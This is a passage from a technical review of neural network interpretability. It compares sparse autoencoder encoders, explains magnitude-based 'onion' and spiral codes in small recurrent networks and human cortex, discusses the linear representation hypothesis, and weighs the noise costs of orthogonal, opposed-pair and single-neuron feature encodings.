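To get past this limit, Vompa added iterative hard thresholding to a TopK autoencoder. The encoder makes its usual first estimate. The autoencoder then reconstructs the activations, measures the error, corrects all the intensities using step sizes learned in training, and again keeps the $k$ largest. The comparison also included an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which subtracts one feature at a time. All versions kept 32 features active and had four times as many features as the layer had dimensions.

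| Encoder | CLIP: $R^2$ of activations | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: $R^2$ of activations | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| 4 refinements | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.098 |
| 16 refinements | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

The added loss is the increase in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. On CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, refinement clearly helped, with most of the gain coming from the first four passes. On the language model Qwen3-4B, refinement left the $R^2$ unchanged, and 16 passes made the predictions worse. Matching pursuit did best on both models. Vompa attributes the method's large advantage on Qwen to a few extreme intensities, which matching pursuit can subtract before they distort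 the estimates of weaker features. Matching pursuit also takes about as much computation as 16 refinement passes.

The $R^2$ in this comparison measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. It does not directly measure whether the intensities are right, because the true features of these models are unknown and many different lists of intensities can rebuild the same activations. Each autoencoder also learned its own representation vectors during training, so a better reconstruction could come from a better search, better vectors, or both.

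Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these causes with artificial data, where the true features are known. They trained autoencoders on some combinations of features and tested them on new ones, where the autoencoders failed. To test whether the one-pass encoder was at fault, since it learns from the combinations it sees in training, they kept the learned vectors and replaced the encoder with FISTA, which solves each input from scratch. The gap remained. With the true vectors, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested. Many of the learned vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions, an error that no search for the features could correct.

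The theoretical limit on one-pass encoders is real, but it was not the main obstacle in these experiments. FISTA can still be worth the computation when paired with vectors learned for it. On activations from the small language model Pythia-70M, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that this combination was the only unsupervised method whose features supported better classifiers than the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets.

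## Features that share a direction and differ in magnitude

In a magnitude encoding, features have the same direction, so a decoder has only the length along that direction to work with. The smallest case is a single neuron that adds one feature at scale 2 and another at scale 1:

$$h = 2f_1 + f_2$$

If the intensities can take any value from 0 to 1, no decoder can recover them. The inputs $(f_1, f_2) = (0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both give $h = 1$, and so does every weighted average of them. Sparsity doesn't help, because each of those two inputs has only one active feature.

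On/off features do not collide. Their four combinations give four different values:

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

A threshold at $h = 1.5$ reads $f_1$. But as $h$ rises from 0 to 3, $f_2$ goes off, on, off, on, so no single threshold can read it. Once a decoder has read $f_1$, it can subtract $2f_1$ from $h$, which leaves $f_2$. This method, called peeling, reads the feature with the largest scale, subtracts its contribution, and moves on to the next.

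The one-neuron code from the previous section, $h = f_1 - f_2$, failed when both features were on. This code works for every combination of features, so it requires discrete intensities but not sparsity.

### Linear scores along a shared direction

Suppose the features are independent, have the same variance $v$ and enter the sum at scales $c_i$. The covariance of $h$ with $f_i$ is then $c_i v$, and the variance of $h$ is $v$ times the sum of the squared scales. The best linear probe for a feature has an $R^2$ equal to the squared correlation:

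$$R_i^2 = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

With scales of 2 and 1, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. They add up to 1, the maximum total for linear probes on one dimension. Increasing the ratio between the scales raises the score of the feature with the larger scale and lowers the other score. With scales of 10 and 1, the scores are 0.99 and 0.01.

A threshold cannot recover $f_2$ from the output of its best linear probe. The probe returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the four values of $h$. Its output is higher when only $f_1$ is on (0.6) than when only $f_2$ is on (0.4), and no threshold can reverse that order. Thresholding did work for rare features with nearly orthogonal directions, so a low $R^2$ need not matter in that case.

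One layer of ReLUs can read $f_2$, since

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-2)$$

equals $f_2$ at all four values. This gets expensive quickly. If every scale is half the one above it, the $i$-th feature from the top switches between off and on $2^i - 1$ times as $h$ rises, and a single layer needs about one ReLU for each switch. The tenth feature would take roughly a thousand. Peeling reaches it in ten steps.

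### When peeling works

Suppose $m$ on/off features share a direction, with scales $c_1 > c_2 > \dots > c_m$, and noise shifts the length by at most $\eta$. When the top feature is off, $h$ is at most $c_2 + \dots + c_m + \eta$. When it is on, $h$ is at least $c_1 - \eta$. A threshold can separate the two cases if the second number is larger. After the subtraction, the same argument applies to the next feature, so peeling succeeds if, for every $i$,

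$$c_i > c_{i+1} + \dots + c_m + 2\eta.$$

Each scale must exceed the sum of all smaller scales by more than $2\eta$ to leave room for the noise. The smallest must therefore be larger than $2\eta$, and the minimum doubles with each additional feature, so the largest must exceed $2^m\eta$. Ten features need a top scale about a thousand times the noise, and twenty need about a million times. Each additional feature thus requires one more bit of precision. If features take $q$ evenly spaced values instead of two, the minimum scale grows by a factor of $q$ per feature.

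A better decoder would not reduce the range of lengths needed, because the features have $2^m$ combinations, each combination must have its own value of $h$, and neighboring values must be more than $2\eta$ apart. Doubling the scale at every step already places these values as close together as possible given the noise.

Some magnitude codes can be decoded, but not by peeling off the largest feature first. With scales 3, 5, 6 and 7, each of the sixteen combinations has a different sum, so a decoder with a list of all the sums could read every feature. But 3 and 5 add up to 8, so a total above 7 does not mean that the feature with scale 7 is on.

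The smallest feature doesn't need discrete values, because a feature only has to leave gaps between its values to make room for smaller features. In $h = 2f_1 + f_2$, if $f_1$ is 0 or 1 and $f_2$ can be anything from 0 to 1, then $h$ lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The range that $h$ falls in determines $f_1$, and subtracting $2f_1$ from $h$ gives $f_2$ exactly.

An error in decoding the larger feature can also cause an error in the smaller one. Suppose only $f_2$ is on, and noise raises $h$ from 1 to 1.6. Because $h$ is now above the threshold of 1.5, the decoder wrongly reports that $f_1$ is on and subtracts 2. The remainder is −0.4, so the decoder also wrongly reports that $f_2$ is off.

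### Storing a sequence in layers

The networks in which Csordás and colleagues found such a code were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps everything it remembers in one vector of fixed size. At step $t$ it computes

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is a candidate for the new state, based on the latest symbol and the old state, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $z_t$, the gate, lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each neuron's old value the candidate replaces.

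Each network received one to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30, followed by a marker, and then had to repeat the sequence. During repetition, each symbol it produced became its next input. The researchers trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 neurons, on a million sequences.

An onion representation stores a sequence with one direction per symbol and marks position by magnitude. It needs 30 directions, which can all be orthogonal in 48 neurons. Giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would take 270, too many to be orthogonal in 48 neurons.

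To show how this could work, Csordás and colleagues built a toy network that adds the first symbol's vector at scale 1 and multiplies the scale by 0.4 at each step. After the marker, it subtracts its own outputs at the same scales, again starting from 1. Take two symbols with the vectors $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$. The sequence B, A, B becomes

$$h = B + 0.4A + 0.16B = (0.4,\ 1.16).$$

The larger entry belongs to B, so the network outputs B. It then subtracts B at scale 1, which leaves $(0.4, 0.16)$, and outputs A. Subtracting A at scale 0.4 leaves $(0, 0.16)$, so it outputs B last. The network recovers both copies of B even though they lie along the same direction.

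The peeling condition requires the factor to be below one half. With a factor of 0.4, all the later symbols together contribute less than $0.4 + 0.16 + \dots = 2/3$, so the first symbol always has the largest total. With a factor of 0.6, the sequence A, B, B, B would give B a total of 1.18 against 1 for A, and the network would output B first instead of A. Only the toy network's symbol vectors and output layer were trained, and all five trained copies repeated the validation sequences perfectly.

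By the ninth position the scale has fallen to about 0.0007. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, rounds numbers near 1 to steps of 0.004 or more, so it can lose differences this small. Csordás and colleagues still found that trained GRUs worked in this format. They suggest that many neurons hold redundant copies at different scales, and leave open how many symbols such a code can store.

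### What the trained networks stored

Before they considered onion representations, the researchers expected each position to have its own linear subspace, and they tested this by swapping parts of the memory. For example, to turn the stored sequence X, D, Y, C into B, D, A, C, they would take a second sequence with B in first place and A in third, and copy over only the part of its state that belonged to those two positions. If the network then repeated B, D, A, C, the subspaces were correct. The researchers used training to search for the best subspaces and kept the GRU itself fixed.

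This worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest. Subspaces for pairs of neighboring symbols explained the medium-sized networks, but not those with 48 or 64 neurons, which still repeated 95 to 97 percent of sequences correctly.

In a network with 1,024 neurons, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions in the sequence. When a group closed, its neurons stopped updating and kept one symbol. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol was stored at a smaller magnitude than the one before.

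Csordás and colleagues then tried an edit based on scale. To replace the symbol at position $j$, they added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, multiplied by a scale for that position:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The symbol vectors and the parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned, with separate values for each neuron. The table gives the accuracy of the edits and of three probes that had to read the whole sequence from the final state.

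| Neurons | Swap, one subspace per position | Swap, one subspace per pair | Scaling edit | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe, one pass | Sequential probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
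| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scaling edit is weaker evidence for a magnitude code than the probes are, because it works at every size, including those where each position has its own subspace. Since every neuron has a separate scale, the edit can imitate a network in which different neurons store different positions. The scales do have to vary properly, though. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both fixed at 1, the edit's accuracy at 64 neurons dropped from 87 to 21 percent.

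At 64 neurons, a linear probe recovers almost nothing, and a small neural network that reads all positions in one pass does hardly better. A sequential probe reaches 97 percent by identifying the dominant symbol, subtracting that symbol's vector at the learned scale, and repeating. The state therefore contains the information, in a form that can be decoded one symbol at a time.

Lack of space only partly explains why the small networks used this code. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, so they had no easy way to peel. With 64 neurons, these networks solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe read 89 percent of their sequences. A linear code works at that size because there are about seven neurons per position, and 30 directions in seven dimensions are easy to tell apart if only one is present. Even so,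 networks of that size learned the onion code when feedback made peeling easy. The networks without feedback had difficulty with the task only at 48 neurons.

### Scale and rotation in a network that repeats words

Random symbols are an artificial test, because in real words one sound constrains the next. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for onion representations in a network that repeats English words. The network is an LSTM, which is related to the GRU but has a state made of two parts, each with 128 numbers. It learned the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. After training, it also repeated 97 percent of invented words that sound like English.

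The researchers isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the network's state before the phoneme from its state after it. The length of this difference was smaller at later positions, as the onion account predicts. Untrained copies of the network showed no such decline, so training produced it.

One phoneme's contributions at two positions had similar directions when the positions were neighboring, but the similarity fell with distance and approached zero for positions far apart. This does not match the account that position affects only the scale, because the contributions would then be parallel.

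Neighboring sounds could also cause such a drift, so Momeni and colleagues tested edits that don't depend on the surrounding phonemes. They compared the scaling edit of Csordás and colleagues with a "spiral" version, which steadily shrinks a phoneme's contribution and also rotates it. The spiral edit treats the state's 256 numbers as 128 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows in proportion to position, at a learned rate.

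| Result of the edit | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real word becomes an invented one | 0.000 | 0.173 | 0.631 | 0.723 |
| An invented word becomes a real one | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.901 | 0.927 |

Most of the spiral's advantage comes from the fourth position onwards, where the scales have become too small and too similar to mark the position well. Extra flexibility does not explain it, because the spiral has fewer adjustable numbers than the onion. Adding rotation to a steadily shrinking scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, while adding it to the onion's scale lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. (The onion formula includes a term that grows with position, so it already lets the direction drift somewhat.)

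The two versions performed about equally well when both the original and the edited word were real, at 99.4 and 99.6 percent. The gap appears mainly when the edit creates an invented word, and in that case the starting point for the phoneme vectors matters almost as much as the choice of version. The spiral scored 0.72 with one starting point and 0.81 with another. Exponential decay has little support, because a version without rotation whose scale changed linearly with position scored 0.66, as high as the onion. An unconstrained edit reached 0.78, so the spiral doesn't capture everything. Rotation of some kind seems well supported in this network, but the evidence for a precise spiral is weaker.

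A large share of the failures occurred because many random substitutions create sequences that no English word contains, rather than because of the geometry. Excluding edits that produced unfamiliar runs of three phonemes raised the spiral's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.87.

Rotation moves the code part of the way from a magnitude encoding to an angular one. Once two positions have different directions, a linear probe can in principle separate them, with noise that depends on the angle between them. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether larger networks turn the directions further, until they are at right angles. That would connect the onions in the smallest GRUs with the separate subspaces in the largest, but so far the spiral has been studied in only one trained network.

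### Recordings from the human auditory cortex

Momeni and colleagues also looked for a magnitude code in people. They used recordings from 20 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the brain for clinical reasons and who listened to 152 short sentences. The analysis covers 59 electrodes from nine of these patients, all in the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech. For each phoneme after the first in a word, the researchers subtracted each electrode's average activity during the previous phoneme from its average during the current one. This gives a vector of 59 numbers, one per electrode, with a length and a direction.

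Across 1,110 such vectors, length fell with position in the word (rank correlation −0.38). Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and predictable sounds evoke weaker responses, so the researchers repeated the analysis within four groups of similarly predictable phonemes. Length still fell in all four, apart from a rise at the fourth position in the least predictable group. Direction carried some information about the sound: two consonants or two vowels produced more similar directions than a consonant and a vowel did.

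These results fit the onion and the spiral equally well, because the recordings have too few repetitions of each phoneme at each position to test for rotation. They also fit simpler explanations. The LSTM's state accumulates a memory of the whole word, and subtracting two states isolates what one phoneme added. Activity in the auditory cortex may instead just follow the current sound and weaken as the word goes on, in which case the decline would be weak evidence of how the brain stores order. Momeni and colleagues conclude only that a magnitude code for position is available in this region, not that the brain reads it.

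### Relative magnitude in small transformers

Transformers do not have to squeeze a sequence into one state, since they can look back at earlier positions. But they still have to combine several items in one vector at times, and then they face the same problem of order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum $x + y$ is useless for ordered pairs, because $y + x$ is the same vector. They describe a solution that uses direction, additive matrix binding:

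$$r = Ax + By$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two fixed matrices. If they are random rotations and the original feature vectors are nearly orthogonal, the rotated copies are nearly orthogonal too, and matched probes can read which feature came first and which second. However, every feature now needs two directions.

A magnitude code needs no extra directions. It stores the pair as, for instance, $0.7x + 0.3y$, where the larger reading belongs to the first item. *Order by Scale* reports that a small transformer with only attention layers learned this kind of code for order rather than matrix binding. Because order depends only on the relative strength of the two items, the code would still work after the rescaling that most language models apply to their activations between layers, which changes both readings by the same factor.

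*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examined how sparse autoencoders decompose such activations. In one autoencoder, the value of one learned feature had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the transformer attended to the first input than to the second. For 98 percent of the features, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Rescaling that one feature made the transformer swap the order of 49.8 percent of all its outputs, and 77.8 percent of those where the feature was active. An analysis that recorded only whether the feature was active would not have revealed its function.

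### Do onions refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Csordás and colleagues present their small GRUs as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the strong and weak versions in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title, but for philosophical reasons unrelated to the GRU result.

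How much a linear probe can read from the onion code depends on what counts as a feature. It cannot read most of the 270 combinations of symbol and position. The features could instead be the 30 symbols, with each symbol's intensity equal to the sum of the scales at which it occurs. The sequence B, A, B then has A at 0.4 and B at 1.16. In the toy network with orthogonal symbol vectors, matched probes read these intensities exactly, so the code is linear in them. Working out from 1.16 that B is in the first and third positions requires a nonlinear step.

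Stopping there would be a problematic defense of the strong hypothesis, because the network has to output the right symbol at the right time and therefore uses the symbol in third place. An intensity of 1.16 also doesn't measure how strongly B is present in any ordinary sense. In the discussion below the essay, Smith describes this sort of defense, which relies on a vaguer definition of "feature", as common.

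Changing the features is sometimes justified, however. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. The first probes did poorly because the features were badly chosen, not because the representation was nonlinear. Csordás and colleagues tested one alternative set of features, pairs of symbols, which failed in the smallest networks, but nobody can test every alternative.

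Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of different claims, and that evidence about one member need not carry over to another. The toy onion bears them out. It satisfies some of the claims they distinguish and violates others:

| Version of the claim | The toy onion code |
|---|---|
| Displacement: a given change of feature always moves the activations by the same vector | Holds. Replacing A with B at position 3 always adds $0.16(B - A)$. |
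| Superposition: the activations are a weighted sum of feature vectors | Holds, with one vector for each symbol at each position. |
| Decoding: a weighted sum of the activations reads the feature | Holds with a threshold for the first position only. |
| Subspace: each feature varies within a linear subspace of its own | Fails for positions, which all share the same directions. |

In the terms of Garg and colleagues, the onion has linear representation without linear accessibility, so it is no threat to the additive formula.

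Storing features by magnitude conflicts with Olah's definition in Anthropic's 2024 note, which requires that scaling a feature's vector change only the feature's intensity. In the toy network, multiplying a symbol's contribution by 2.5 moves the symbol one position earlier. Olah thought interpretability research could easily adapt to features with several dimensions, but that a failure of linearity in this sense would send it "back to the drawing board".

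Whether it has to go back depends on how common such codes are, and the evidence on that is thin. The onion code was necessary only in GRUs with 48 or 64 neurons. Networks with 512 or more neurons gave each position its own subspace. The task also suits the code unusually well, because repeating a sequence requires the symbols one at a time and in order. A network that needed the fifth symbol first would have to remove four others to get it, and Csordás and colleagues accept that onion codes cannot serve as a general memory.

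They are less willing to dismiss the result as a quirk of small networks, because large language models, though bigger, also have far more features to store in each layer and may face similar pressure to compress. That is a reasonable argument for looking for the effect in language models, but it leaves out sparsity. Storing features in nearly orthogonal directions requires that few of them be active at once. Language models can exploit such sparsity, but the repeat task offers less of it because a nine-symbol sequence fills all nine positions at once.

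No one has yet demonstrated an onion code in a large language model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers and cites the onion result as partly based on reduced-scale language models. But Csordás and colleagues trained only GRUs and say they did not test transformers. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for onion codes in language models to future work. Features that need more than one dimension are better evidence against the strong hypothesis in transformers. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

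The lack of examples is limited evidence against onion representations in language models, because researchers have not looked for them with suitable tools. Linear probes and subspace swaps both scored close to zero on GRUs that held nearly the whole sequence in memory. Finding one in a language model would take a decoder that subtracts each feature after reading it, and researchers would first have to guess which features share a direction and in what order to remove them.

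## The costs of the three encodings compared

Suppose a layer must store eight on/off features, which can occur in $2^8 = 256$ patterns. It can store them orthogonally in eight neurons, as opposed pairs in four neurons, or at eight different scales in one neuron. Opposed pairs use fewer neurons but make some patterns indistinguishable, while storing everything in one neuron works only when there is very little noise.

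### Eight features stored three ways

The orthogonal code gives each feature its own neuron. A threshold of 0.5 on that neuron reads the feature, whatever the values of the other seven features, and all 256 patterns are distinct.

With opposed pairs, each neuron holds one feature at scale 1 and another at scale −1:

$$h_1 = f_1 - f_2, \quad h_2 = f_3 - f_4, \quad h_3 = f_5 - f_6, \quad h_4 = f_7 - f_8$$

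Each neuron takes three values, so the layer has $3^4 = 81$ distinguishable states, one for every pattern in which no pair is fully on. In the other 175 patterns at least one pair cancels, and a ReLU decoder reports both of its members as off. If each feature is on in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the rest, the share of inputs with such an error is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05^2)^4 \approx 0.01.$$

This 1 percent understates how often the decoder fails when features are active, because two thirds of the inputs have no active feature. When exactly two features are on, the decoder fails on one input in seven, since 4 of the 28 possible pairs are opposed. If each feature is on half the time, it fails on 68 percent of inputs.

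The amount of interference also depends on which features are paired. Shi and colleagues note that features can have opposite directions with little interference in practice if they rarely occur together. Pairing "written in French" with "written in German" would cause far fewer errors than pairing "Christmas" with "December", which often occur together.

The single neuron adds the features with weights that double each time:

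$$h = f_1 + 2f_2 + 4f_3 + \dots + 128f_8$$

Every pattern has its own total $h$ between 0 and 255. The largest feature is on exactly when $h$ exceeds 127.5, but no other feature has a single threshold. For example, the feature with weight 64 is on for totals from 64 to 127 and again from 192 to 255. A decoder that removes features from largest to smallest reaches the smallest one after seven steps.

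We can compare the precision the codes need by limiting the activation vector to a length of $\sqrt8$, which the orthogonal code reaches when all eight features are on. Neighboring states in that code are 1 apart. The single neuron has to fit 255 steps into the same length, so its neighboring states are about 0.011 ($\sqrt8/255$) apart. To be equally reliable, it must have about 90 times less noise.

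Suppose each neuron has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The orthogonal code then produces an error on about two inputs in a million. With the single neuron, if all patterns are equally likely, the decoder reads the largest feature correctly 97 percent of the time, the next two 92 and 80 percent of the time, and the fourth about 60 percent of the time. It does little better than chance on the rest.

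A small error in the total can also change many features at once. A total of 127 means the seven smaller features are on, and 128 means only the largest is on, so a shift of one step reverses all eight. Arranging the patterns so that neighbors differ in only one feature would prevent this, but the activation would no longer be a sum of the features' contributions. Vompa describes a more extreme code that lists the index and value of each active feature. It needs only about two numbers per active feature, but one corrupted index assigns a value to an unrelated feature. In a linear readout, by contrast, a slight disturbance changes the estimates only slightly.

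| | Orthogonal | Opposed pairs | Eight scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Distinct states | 256 | 81 | 256 |
| Limit on joint activity | None | At most one member of each pair | None |
| Distance between neighboring states, for a maximum length of $\sqrt8$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.011 |
| Intensities | Continuous | Continuous, but not negative | Discrete, except for the smallest feature |
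| Access | Any feature directly | Any feature directly | Largest feature first |
| Decoder | Weighted sum | Weighted sum and ReLU | Repeated threshold and subtraction |
| $R^2$ of the best linear probe | 1 | 0.5 | From 0.75 for the largest feature to 0.00005 for the smallest |

Opposed pairs have the widest spacing in the table partly because they use both sides of zero. Centering the values of the other two codes on zero would double their spacing, to 2 and 0.022, without changing the factor of 90 between them.

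The codes also differ in how easy they are to edit. Suppose a researcher adds a feature's vector to turn the feature on, not knowing it is already on. In the orthogonal code, that feature's neuron rises to 2 and the others stay the same. In the single neuron, adding a second 64 causes a carry, as in binary addition, so the feature with weight 64 now reads as off and the one with weight 128 switches too. In an opposed pair, adding a feature's vector while its partner is on cancels the partner, so both features read as off.

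### Trading neurons for precision

A layer can also spread the scales over several neurons. With weights of 1 and 2 on each of four neurons, every neuron has four possible values, which again gives $4^4 = 256$ patterns. The spacing shrinks slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Neurons | Features per neuron | Distance between states | Noise must be smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
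| 4 | 2 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.011 | 90 |

The first halving of the number of neurons roughly halves the tolerable noise, while the last reduces it twelvefold. A mild magnitude encoding therefore loses fairly little noise tolerance. Opposed pairs tolerate three times as much noise as the four-neuron magnitude encoding (or one and a half times as much if both codes are centered), but they confuse 175 patterns.

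Opposed pairs inevitably lose some information. Shi and colleagues point out that precision limits the number of states a layer can distinguish, and that rearranging the feature directions doesn't raise this limit. Distinguishing 256 patterns takes 8 bits, but four neurons with three values each provide only 6.3. If each feature is on 5 percent of the time, however, a pattern carries just 2.3 bits of information on average. Opposed pairs make use of this because the patterns they fail to distinguish rarely occur.

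The difference grows as the layer stores more features. Adding a ninth feature to the single neuron would halve the noise it can tolerate. Vompa shows that with nearly orthogonal directions, the guaranteed noise tolerance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. If we ignore interference and require every matched reading to be within 0.5 of the true value with 99 percent probability, normally distributed noise can have a standard deviation of up to 0.13 for eight features and 0.086 for 100,000.

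Continuous intensities make sharing a neuron harder. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two values $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, into one number:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With $Z = 10$, the values $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.62$ give $t = 0.362$. The first digit after the decimal point shows that $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remaining digits give $y$. Reading $y$ back from $t$ multiplies any noise in $t$ by ten.

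Even a coarse version can be accurate. Suppose both values are uniformly distributed and $Z = 3$. A decoder that returns the middle of the correct third has a mean squared error of 1/108 for $x$ and recovers $y$ exactly. If the neuron stored only $y$, a decoder that guessed the mean of $x$ would have an error of 1/12. However, a network has to approximate the jumps in this code with steep ramps, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that it would need 36 neurons to pack and unpack the values before the scheme beat a linear one. Saving one dimension may not be worth using those neurons unless the packed value passes through many layers before the network uses it.

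### Codes on the boundary

Opposed pairs store both features on one line, as a magnitude encoding does, but a decoder tells them apart by sign. They behave more like an angular encoding because their intensities can vary continuously and errors occur when both features are active. Their interference is negative, so a ReLU can remove it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise associates harmful interference with positive dot products. All this assumes that intensities are never negative, since $f_1$ at −1 would look the same as $f_2$ at 1.

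A code can also combine sign and scale. For example, $h = 2f_1 - f_2$ gives the distinct values 0, 2, −1 and 1 for the four on/off patterns. Its largest magnitude is 2, compared with 3 for $2f_1 + f_2$, so it tolerates 1.5 times as much noise under the same limit on length. If only one feature is active at a time, both can have continuous intensities, because the sign identifies the feature. If both can be active at once, continuous intensities make the code ambiguous, because $h = 1$ could mean that both features are fully on or that $f_1$ alone is at 0.5.

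When two features have the same direction and the same scale, a decoder can read only their sum. This arrangement can still minimize squared error. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved their toy model exactly for two features, one neuron and no bias. When both features are important and often active, nearly equal weights of about 0.71 can give the lowest error. The decoder then estimates each feature as the average of the two. If both features are always active, with intensities uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the total mean squared error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for storing one feature and outputting zero for the other.

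Other codes combine scale with rotation, like the spiral that Momeni and colleagues found in a word-repeating network. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies small recurrent networks that had to output each input after a fixed delay. At every step, the network multiplies its old state by the same matrix, so an input's representation vector changes as the input gets older. In linear networks with two neurons, the best solution rotates the vector and shrinks it toward zero at each step.

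In this spiral, shrinking helps the network forget inputs it has already had to output, whereas an onion code uses scale to label the inputs. Rotation aligns each input with a fixed readout vector at about the right time. The network therefore reads the inputs in order, as with peeling, but it subtracts nothing, so an error in reading one input doesn't carry over to the next.

Adding a ReLU to the readout gives the network a region where it can hold inputs until they are needed. Any vector in the half of the plane opposite the readout gives a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. Sharma and colleagues found that many vectors can share this region without interference, provided inputs are rare enough that they seldom combine. Shi and colleagues report that selected two-neuron solutions kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, and two with a delay of two. Counting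 each feature once for every time step the network must hold it, including the current one, gives totals of 5, 6 and 6, so holding a feature for one more step took about as much space as storing another feature.

### How the noise model changes the comparison

With unlimited precision and no noise, a single neuron could hold any number of on/off features. The factor of 90 depends on a particular kind of noise and a limit on the largest total length. If the limit applies to each neuron separately, the steps in the single-neuron code are 255 times smaller than those in the orthogonal code. Averaging eight copies with independent noise reduces the factor to 90, but requires as many neurons as the orthogonal code. If the limit applies to the root-mean-square length and each feature is on 5 percent of the time, the factor is about 55.

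Rounding is less of a problem for the single neuron, because bfloat16 can represent every whole number from 0 to 256 and so stores all 256 totals exactly. Between 256 and 512, however, the format skips odd numbers. If a ninth feature with weight 256 were added, the decoder could not reliably read the feature with the smallest weight whenever the ninth was on.

Errors in overall scale are much worse for the magnitude code. A 1 percent error is enough to make a decoder misread totals above 50, but it barely affects thresholding in the orthogonal code. Most language models also rescale activations between layers, giving every activation vector the same length, which erases the total that the magnitude code stores. Vompa observes that this rescaling leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged in an angular encoding. In the orthogonal code, rescaling to length $\sqrt8$ gives each of $k$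 active features a reading of $\sqrt{8/k}$, which is always at least 1, so the threshold of 0.5 still works.

For the single neuron, the same operation turns every nonzero total into the same number. Adding a second neuron with a constant value would prevent this, because rescaling preserves the ratio between the two neurons' values. But the decoder would then be reading the angle of a two-dimensional vector, so the magnitude encoding would have become an angular one.

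If a neuron fails, the orthogonal code loses one feature, the opposed-pair code loses two, and the single-neuron code loses all eight. The cancellation in opposed pairs and the fixed order of access in the single neuron don't depend on noise.

### When each encoding is worth its cost

Orthogonal directions suit features that often occur together and that later layers need independently. Elhage and colleagues give the example of visual neurons that encode spatial frequencies, the fineness of the patterns in an image. These neurons have to represent white noise, which contains all the frequencies at once.

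Their example at the other extreme is an arm reaching for one of several targets that are too far apart to reach together. A layer can represent eight such targets with two neurons by placing their directions 45 degrees apart. If each vector has length $\sqrt8$, the closest states are 2.2 apart, compared with 2.8 for eight orthogonal neurons and 0.35 for a single neuron with eight evenly spaced levels. The angular code uses six fewer neurons than the orthogonal code and keeps most of its noise tolerance. Larger angular codes can allow several active features, but the number of neurons needed depends on how many features are active and whether rare failures are acceptable.

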